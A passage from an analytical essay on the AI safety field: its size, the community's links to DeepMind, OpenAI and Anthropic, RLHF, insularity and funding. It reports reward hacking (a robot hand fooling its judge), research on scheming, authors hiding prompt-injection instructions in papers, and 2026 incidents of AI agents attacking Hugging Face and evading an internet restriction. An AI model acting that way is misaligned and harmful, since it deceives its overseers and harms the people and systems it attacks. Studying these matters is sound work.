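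The list has some mistakes. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and the printed technical entries add up to 649, not 645. Epoch AI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety are each on both the technical list and the other one. Dividing their staff this way is reasonable, but together with the Apart Research duplicate it means the 115 entries cover only 108 organisations. These problems have little effect on the overall results. Removing 50 people from the 2025 total would lower its growth rate from 40 to 38 percent.

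The staff numbers are less reliable. Many people outside technical research spend only part of their time on AI safety, and McAleese guessed how much. He counted 25 full-time-equivalent staff at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated. He also counted people who run training programmes and shared offices as technical staff, including 20 at MATS.

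McAleese also missed people. His technical list has one Chinese group, at Peking University, and the active groups it lists at universities elsewhere have only about 120 staff. An academic who works on technical safety told him that many people do such research without using the label or joining a safety organisation. McAleese accepted that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The academic expected the missing people to outnumber those wrongly included, which seems likely. This makes the total too low, but it affects the growth rate only if the missing share has changed since 2022.

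The spring 2026 count of fellowships came with a newer but much rougher estimate of the field's size, at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. Only months earlier, McAleese had found almost as many people in other roles as in research, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of the field. If 2,000 or more fellows did train in 2026, they outnumbered everyone on McAleese's lists, which would help explain why so many struggle to find a job afterwards.

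### Counting organisations and papers

In 2026 a LessWrong user published a dataset of 323 AI safety events from 2005 to mid-2026, including new organisations, grants, laws and important papers. It lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven founded in 2025.

The dataset's author warns that these counts reflect how much was recorded, and that recent years got more attention. The dataset also takes its new organisations from an analysis of the field's growth on the EA Forum, evidently McAleese's, so it doesn't independently confirm his count. The apparent drop in his lists from 26 entries for 2024 to seven for 2025 means little, because he made the lists in September and very young organisations are hard to find.

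The dataset's count of papers owes nothing to McAleese. The author searched arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers, for phrases specific to AI safety and counted each matching paper once:

| Year | Safety papers | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | +22% |
| 2023 | 890 | +108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | +146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | +74% |

The number of papers grew by about 82 percent a year, twice the rate for staff. People at safety organisations can't have become that much more productive, so many of the new papers probably come from researchers McAleese did not count. Some may be on subjects that people already studied under another name. Safety became fashionable after ChatGPT, and an author who once wrote about "robustness" could now mention "alignment" in the abstract.

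The choice of search terms can greatly change a count of papers. The number of interpretability papers fell severalfold when the author stopped searching for the word "interpretability" alone, which also matches many ordinary machine learning papers. Papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because companies adopted the technique for their commercial products. These counts don't measure how much researchers learned.

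AI research as a whole has grown more slowly, at least by number of publications. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, which is growth of roughly 9 percent a year. The 890 safety papers of 2023 would be less than 0.4 percent of that year's total. This comparison is crude, because the two counts cover different kinds of publication and most of the decade came before ChatGPT, but no plausible correction would make safety a large part of AI research.

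The leading companies have grown faster than either. Kidd thinks they double or triple in size each year, apparently measured by staff, while the number of working safety researchers grows by about 25 percent. After three years at those rates, a company that doubled annually would be eight times its original size, while the number of safety researchers would have slightly less than doubled.

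## How people and ideas from the community reached the AI companies

Three of the AI companies now growing much faster than the safety field have roots in it. Yudkowsky introduced one of DeepMind's founders to the company's first major investor. Fear of DeepMind helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and researchers unhappy with OpenAI left to start Anthropic.

### DeepMind's first investors

In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain wanted money to build AGI, when few investors took the idea seriously. According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), whose *New York Times* article *Ego, fear and money* drew on more than 80 interviews, all three had some connection to Yudkowsky, and he introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, whom he planned to win over with chess. Thiel and his firm invested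 £1.4 million, about $2.25 million.

Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, according to a correction he apparently wrote himself in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. It missed the first round, although he sometimes gets credit as another original backer. Musk invested after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and mainstream for him, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

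Google eventually bought DeepMind for $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more money but rejected their conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. The founders' worries about AI were therefore sincere enough that they accepted less money. Hassabis might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help, but hardly anyone else would have funded such a company in 2010.

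### The emails behind OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what start-up employees earn. In a later email, he said the mission would be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual ...". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes both emails.

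Altman had started by asking whether to prevent AI, but he ended up planning to build it. He later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Musk had his own reasons. Google had bought DeepMind, and that July he fell out with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI launched by the end of the year.

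Most of these emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and a LessWrong user gathered them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. Musk gave about $38 million in all, according to Fortune (2026), somewhat more than Open Philanthropy's $30 million. In 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that he too feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and that he opposed giving Musk control of OpenAI for the same reason. Musk left in early 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

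Several people who worried about AI risk had important jobs at OpenAI. Dario Amodei led the work on large language models, and Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 to work on alignment.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the research.

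Its best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would one day have to. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training data for GPT-4. With a small change to the training method, GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was much better than the model that labeled its data, but worse than GPT-4 would have done if trained on correct labels.

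In November 2023 Sutskever and three other board members dismissed Altman, saying they could no longer trust him. Altman returned five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months into its planned four years, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the 20 percent of computing power it was promised.

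### Anthropic

Amodei's group had left OpenAI much earlier. He thought the Microsoft deal was making the company too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and other researchers had asked the board to remove Altman. When the attempt failed, they resigned, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic.

Much of Anthropic's early funding came from investors with ties to effective altruism. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022, including $500 million from FTX. From 2023 the company relied on much larger sums from technology companies, including $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

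Anthropic's leaders have since kept their distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in March 2025 that she did not identify with effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic about two months earlier. She may have described her own views accurately, but her answer gave readers little idea of how much the movement's people and money had helped the company.

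### How RLHF works

The most serious charge against these researchers is that they sped up the technology they feared. It rests largely on RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually begin with a language model that can already predict text and train it to imitate good answers written by people. RLHF then has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person says which is better.
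2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this comes to 73 percent. If the person actually chose B, training raises B's score and lowers A's.
3. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

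The reward model only imitates human judgement, so a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Training aims to maximise *r* − β ln(*p*new / *p*old), where *r* is the reward model's score, the *p*s are the new and old probabilities of giving that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, an answer that scores 3 but has become 50 times as likely is worth 3 − 0.5 ln 50, or about 1.0. A plainer answer that scores 2 and has become twice as likely is worth about 1.7, so training favours it.

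A few thousand comparisons can therefore guide training on far more answers. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The method directly addressed problems like the boat in the lagoon. The researchers also found its main weakness, which is that a system can learn behavior that only looks successful to the human judge. For example, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera.

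### From safety project to ChatGPT

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI whose work people can't check unaided. Irving proposed one such method, "debate", in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. He hoped the judge would find it easier to spot a false argument than to find the truth alone.

OpenAI first applied RLHF, a technique from alignment research, to language models in 2019, then used it to improve their summaries. In January 2022, it announced InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF to follow customers' instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) to those of ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

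A related project, WebGPT, let a model search the internet before it answered. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls that the project's leader, John Schulman, described it as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined because of this argument. A colleague later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and billions of dollars of investment in AI followed.

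Ngo tells a similar story about the other two companies. DeepMind's leaders expected AGI to come from agents in virtual worlds, and one team built a huge simulated world, Gaia, where agents could hunt and eat each other. They paid little attention to GPT-2. Irving then arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains much of what people have learned about the world. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy.

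Anthropic described its first paper as an attempt to tackle alignment directly, by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. As Ngo points out, the company first had to build the assistant. This assistant was a forerunner of Anthropic's commercial model, Claude.

Ngo calls this style of work "pragmatic alignment". He accuses its supporters of accepting almost any argument that building AI would make it safer, and of hardly ever criticising powerful people who misused such arguments. He says people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and then did the opposite, have not earned anyone's trust, though he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He includes himself in this complaint, and admits he once strongly downvoted a post that criticised the companies.

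One of Ngo's main examples is the argument from "overhang". If chips keep improving while developers hold back, somebody can later make a dangerous jump by using all the spare computing power at once. Steady progress now might therefore make later progress slower and safer. Christiano applied this argument both to RLHF and to investment in language models, and Ngo recalls Altman applying it to faster progress in algorithms. Ngo objects that each person picked something to speed up and assumed that something else would hold progress back. A commenter replied that the point was to gain more months at the stage when models are nearly dangerous and research and politics can achieve most, not to delay the arrival date. This version of the argument is better, but its supporters still have to show that they gained those months.

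### Would others have built the same systems?

Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies by citing the InstructGPT result, and says the larger model in that comparison had received such training. But OpenAI's announcement compared InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3, so the result alone doesn't show whether imitation would have been enough. In the same tests, a better prompt improved GPT-3's answers, training on good examples improved them more, and RLHF improved them further.

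Christiano had also left OpenAI in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, and Ngo reports that Christiano opposed the plan to scale up GPT-2. The charge applies much more strongly to Amodei, who led the expansion of GPT-3's training to 10,000 specialised chips, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Ngo had also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size, but withdrew that accusation after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

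Ngo's strongest reply to the argument that "someone else would have done it" is that this other person usually belonged to the same community. By late 2022 Anthropic had Claude and DeepMind had Sparrow, and people concerned about alignment had led both projects. But Google had demonstrated another chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 without them. Two of LaMDA's main developers left to found Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. So a popular chatbot would probably have appeared soon anyway. However, Google had kept LaMDA to itself and hurried to release a rival only after ChatGPT succeeded, so OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT probably made the race start sooner.

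There is also some evidence about the effect of withholding ideas. A researcher known as Janus knew for more than a year that language models reason better when asked to write out their steps, but didn't publicise it widely. A commenter who is evidently Leo Gao, of the research group EleutherAI, persuaded colleagues there to keep quiet about it too. Google researchers published the technique in January 2022, and Gao now doubts that the silence made any difference.

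This example supports the companies' defenders, but it concerns a trick that anyone with access to a model could discover in an afternoon. Training GPT-3, by contrast, took thousands of chips and managers willing to risk money on them, and DeepMind's leaders were backing a different approach. Acceleration is most plausible where a few people redirected a large budget, as Irving did at DeepMind. Without them, progress might have been delayed by months or a few years, though nobody has measured this.

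Researchers who hold back from advancing AI capabilities also get little reward for it. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI and now leads a research group in Prague, wrote that in early 2023 his group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose not to pursue them. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money for some time afterward.

### Does safety research need advanced models?

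Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the work in a long exchange under Ngo's post. He thought Christiano was right to study RLHF before more elaborate methods such as debate. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debate helped or only the human feedback used with it.

Marks also thought things could have gone much worse. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they usually don't do the damage they could. He hopes each generation of AI will be safe and useful enough to help researchers make the next one safe. Ngo replied that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so such a plan would seem to be working until it failed.

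Another LessWrong user, Raemon, argued that companies will fix obvious faults anyway because faulty products don't sell. On this view, fixing them early mostly brings forward the next model and leaves less time for harder problems that customers don't notice. This is a good reason for safety researchers to avoid work the companies would pay for anyway, but it is a weaker objection to research that outsiders can use. Marks agreed that whether outsiders could use his work was a fair test of it. He admitted that he now publishes less than before, partly because some of his work would help competitors.

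When Irving explained why he left DeepMind for the British government's AI institute, he wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Readers showed Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised a 2020 paper on training models to summarise, because its researchers had measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too hard. Ngo wrote that this moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet at the time. The research's harm can't have been very obvious if the field's best-known pessimist saw value in it.

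### Does a safety-minded company change its rivals?

Anthropic's defenders say a company at the frontier can set an example and get governments to listen. There is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months.

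People inside a company can also change what it is willing to say. A commenter who worked on communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalled that the company told researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science fiction. Months of internal argument changed this, and the arrival of people such as Irving and Rohin Shah helped.

But Anthropic weakened the example it had set when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is reasonable if a pause would only hand the lead to someone more reckless. But the company's restraint now depends on its rivals, a dependence that a safety-minded company was supposed to change.

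The companies slowed down that summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra". After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, the company stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in its August post "Improving our alignment and security efforts". In late September OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

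These pauses were costly, and they are evidence against the critics' view that the companies would never stop for safety. But the pauses followed accidents, and they don't show that companies with roots in the safety field behave differently from others. Meta has few such roots, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" is better evidence of influence. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Neither company committed to slowing down alone, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. That month it reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less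 than 1 percent in February.

Governments have done less. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. President Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

Also in September, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a commenter who is evidently Ngo objects that ties to OpenAI have led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with too little integrity. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety decisions, so Christiano is now in a better position to slow OpenAI down than he was as an employee.

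## Insularity, peer review and dependence on a few funders

By early 2024 Paul Christiano had held positions at ten organisations, according to AI Watch, an online list of who has worked where in AI safety. They included OpenAI, MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. The count suggests how small the field was, though it covers his whole career and doesn't mean that the jobs conflicted. The people who fund, carry out and judge a piece of research often know one another, and critics think this makes the field's conclusions less reliable.

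### The field as an "epistemic community"

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published a study they had begun in 2022. They argued that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

To find out who did AI safety work, they started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview. They also looked at the job boards of 80,000 Hours, and Ahmed interviewed people in the field. Princeton CITP, the centre where they worked, lists the four "sites" they examined:

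- **Career advice and web forums.** 80,000 Hours told readers that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected, and pointed them to jobs, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. On the forums, people built quickly on one another's unreviewed posts.
- **Forecasting.** Predictions about when AGI will arrive help to explain the urgency that Ahmed noticed.
- **Research papers.** These turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
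- **Prize competitions.** The Future Fund, for example, offered up to $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI.

The group found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. A student might come to the subject through a careers adviser, learn from a forum that AGI is close, and then write a paper on a problem that matters mainly if that forecast is right. The group expected the community's ideas to remain influential because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

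Some of the unity may come from the researchers' starting points, the Future Fund and 80,000 Hours, which both belonged to effective altruism and would naturally lead to people with ties to it. The researchers also chose not to study other communities in depth, so they could not say whether AI safety is more closed than, for instance, economics. Ahmed described most of her interviewees as earnest and said that some did not consider themselves effective altruists. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat.

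The field responded little to the study directly. When somebody shared the introduction on a forum, one reader complained that the main point was hard to find, and another suggested better formatting. But some insiders had worries similar to the study's. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* points out that many people who run clubs and retreats are not experts in AI, and that because they want to recruit, they have little reason to check whether their arguments are sound.

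### Measuring the divide from AI ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model checked the matches, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

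Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly between safety and ethics. They labelled authors the same way, by the keywords in all their papers. They then dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

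The study found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Its percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, and (277 + 214) / 591 is 83.1 percent. If two groups of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

The labels create part of this gap. Two people who write a safety paper together both get its safety keywords, so collaborating makes them look alike. Under these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. The collaborations across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation seems to have assigned to one side. Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network, which makes the two fields look less separate than the headline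 figure does, though one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because a few well-connected authors provide most of them. As a check, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and measured the network again.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
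| The same, after removing 100 well-connected authors | 0% | 0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows barely change with the choice of labels, so the fragility comes mostly from a few very prolific authors, whatever they write about. The last row is better evidence of a divide, though a moderate one.

Safety researchers seldom write papers with ethics researchers, so they have fewer chances to hear a colleague from the other field question their assumptions. But a co-authorship network can't show whether they read the other field's work or change their minds because of it. Surgeons rely on statisticians' findings without writing papers with them, and a closed-minded group could have many outside co-authors who all agree with it. A better test would be to check whether researchers answered particular criticisms and corrected their mistakes.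 The sample also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, so it probably misses some of the people Ahmed's group described.

Researchers may also stay apart for practical reasons. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and tended to value studies of human participants less. But people in every discipline lacked the time, money and access to participants that such studies need. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so researchers elsewhere may be further apart.

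Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared the topics covered by AI safety and AI ethics research, using 69,290 conference papers. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 percent of safety papers and 78 percent of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Some of this contrast comes from how the study defined the fields. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper on a chatbot's racial bias would normally count as ethics.

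The same division appears in company policy. Silva and Oduro note that most AI companies' safety frameworks require action if a model could help build weapons or escape control, but not if it discriminates. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

### Publishing without outside review

In 2023 David Krueger, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at ordinary machine-learning conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers, and others said they were too busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a third reason: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Academics who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability pay little attention to the field's conferences and so reinvent existing methods.

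A more serious danger is that people who share an expectation will see it confirmed. In the 1970s several psychologists taught sign language to apes and reported that the animals were forming sentences. One of them, Herbert Terrace, who had taught a chimpanzee named Nim, later studied his videotapes and concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns that research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, could repeat the mistakes of earlier research on whether apes could learn language. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They add that a small, close-knit group who expect AGI soon wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming,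 and that worried people may over-interpret what they see. By this standard, one transcript of a model lying is weak evidence. Researchers should also report how often the model lied and check whether its instructions pushed it to lie.

This criticism came from people close to the field, since Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute. Outside review would not necessarily fix the problem, as some of the ape research had appeared in the journal *Science*, and Terrace found his mistake by going back to his own recordings. The criticism also doesn't rule out scheming. A year later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and working out why requires this sort of care.

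*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. One person coded this pilot, and even if the ten papers were a fair sample, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent. The test is also harsh, because a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. The pilot included no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison.

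Ordinary peer review also has problems. According to Transformer, reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and so many leave the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. ICML also had to forbid authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get good reviews from chatbots. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and by then a company may have replaced the model the paper is about.

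Peer review doesn't guarantee independence from money either. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, wrote that a small group of industrialists seems to constrain what can appear in mainstream computer science publications.

Open comments can correct some mistakes much faster than a journal can. For example, evidence from readers led Richard Ngo to withdraw an accusation against Dario Amodei. But a forum benefits only from the knowledge of people who read it, and Krueger has warned that some established academics see LessWrong's users as overconfident beginners. *Disciplined iconoclasm* recommends academic publishing to effective altruists partly to help them escape their own "filter bubble". A researcher can get both quick comments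 and journal review by posting a result at once and submitting it to a journal later.

### A few funders

One donor, now called Coefficient Giving, has dominated the field's funding since about 2016, and some smaller funders get part of their money from it. A dominant donor can influence research without giving orders, because researchers can guess what it will pay for. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat. They found various ambitions in this work to direct what experts study, though the people involved did not all agree on them.

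The clearest case of funders' influence on critics concerns a 2021 paper in which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the methods of research on existential risk. Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk* describes losing friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper. One dispute was about whether effective altruist funders might later refuse to support the two of them or their institutions. The post is evidence that people feared losing funding. It doesn't show that any funder punished Cremer or Kemp, but such fear can be enough to keep a more cautious critic quiet.

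Funders can also make a subject fashionable. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain in detail how a neural network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers associated with them. In 2024 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who do academic research on language models, wrote that one reason their colleagues had taken up the subject was that "funders need grant recipients".

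Hendrycks leads an organisation with its own research priorities, and interest may also have grown because early results looked promising. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work in the area, so at least one large employer was able to change its priorities. Transformer, which reported these complaints, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and evidently still felt free to publish them.

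### Evaluators and their friends

METR tests companies' models from outside, so its independence matters more than most organisations' does. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR grew out of Christiano's research centre. When Transformer described these ties, he was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and METR tests OpenAI's models.

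None of this shows that friendship has changed a METR result. In August 2026 METR published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack that can't have pleased OpenAI. A more likely problem is that evaluators who trained with the developers will share the developers' ideas about which dangers are worth testing for. Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether, because for years few other people had the necessary experience. They also save time. Alex Altair, who recently chose researchers for a small alignment group, said strangers took much more effort to vet than people he knew.

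Summerfield and colleagues worry that the wider safety community overstates the dangers of AI, but company research may understate them, if anonymous accounts from former OpenAI staff are right. One former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

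### The movement's ancestry

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the movement's intellectual origins. In a 2024 paper, which Silva and Oduro summarise, Gebru and Torres group seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies grew out of the eugenics movement and kept its ideas about IQ and superior minds. They also compare them to a religion, because they promise utopia and threaten apocalypse. Silva and Oduro conclude that the safety field neglects racism because of these roots.

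Parts of this history are well established, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's time on the Extropians mailing list, but an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The statistics of correlation are valid even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed them, were committed eugenicists. Similarly, whether Omohundro's argument that a machine can't achieve its goal once someone switches it off is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. Wiener and Posner had similar worries without belonging to any of these movements.

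A community's origins matter more when people have to rely on its judgement. A minister who can't check a forecast has to trust the forecaster, and may reasonably ask what kind of future the forecaster hopes for. The critique is also stronger against the field's priorities than against its technical claims, because no experiment can establish how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a wrongful arrest today. People with similar backgrounds may not notice that they have made a choice about this. That is a reason to include other people in the decision, and it doesn't depend on the argument about eugenicists.

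### Proposals for reform

Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, want the two fields to share tests, which might require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. They also propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields. They suggest that interpretability tools could help ethics researchers audit a system for bias, and that methods for consulting the people a system affects could help safety researchers decide which values it should follow. Bo and colleagues recommend more research with human participants but warn against "human-washing", or including people only for show.

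Navaie's proposal, the most detailed, is a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of remaining uncertainty. A three-level scale rates how well a paper meets each principle, and four levels of disclosure allow for results that are dangerous or commercially secret. In a trial on eight published papers, agreement between scores was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply the scale fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that research following the code is more often right.

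Navaie recognises that anyone who adopted the code alone would be at a disadvantage, because rivals could do fewer checks and publish sooner. Navaie therefore intends conferences, funders and laboratories to apply the scoring to everyone. In a field with one dominant donor, that donor could spread the code quickly by requiring it, but would also gain more say over what counts as good research.

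## Whether the growth of the field reflects progress in the research

In 2024 the number of AI safety papers more than doubled, and MIRI, the field's oldest organisation, announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Researchers may publish more every year and still fall behind the technology they are trying to make safe. People who disagree about whether alignment research is progressing also often have different achievements in mind.

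### Four meanings of progress

Progress can be theoretical, meaning a new concept or proof that explains something people did not understand before. It can mean a method that measurably reduces a failure, such as a chatbot flattering its users. It can mean that companies adopt such a method in the systems people use. It can also mean good reason to trust a system more capable than any yet tested, which is what the field's founders wanted.

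Success at one of these need not bring the others:

| Work | New theory | Reduces measured failures | In use | Grounds for trusting stronger systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
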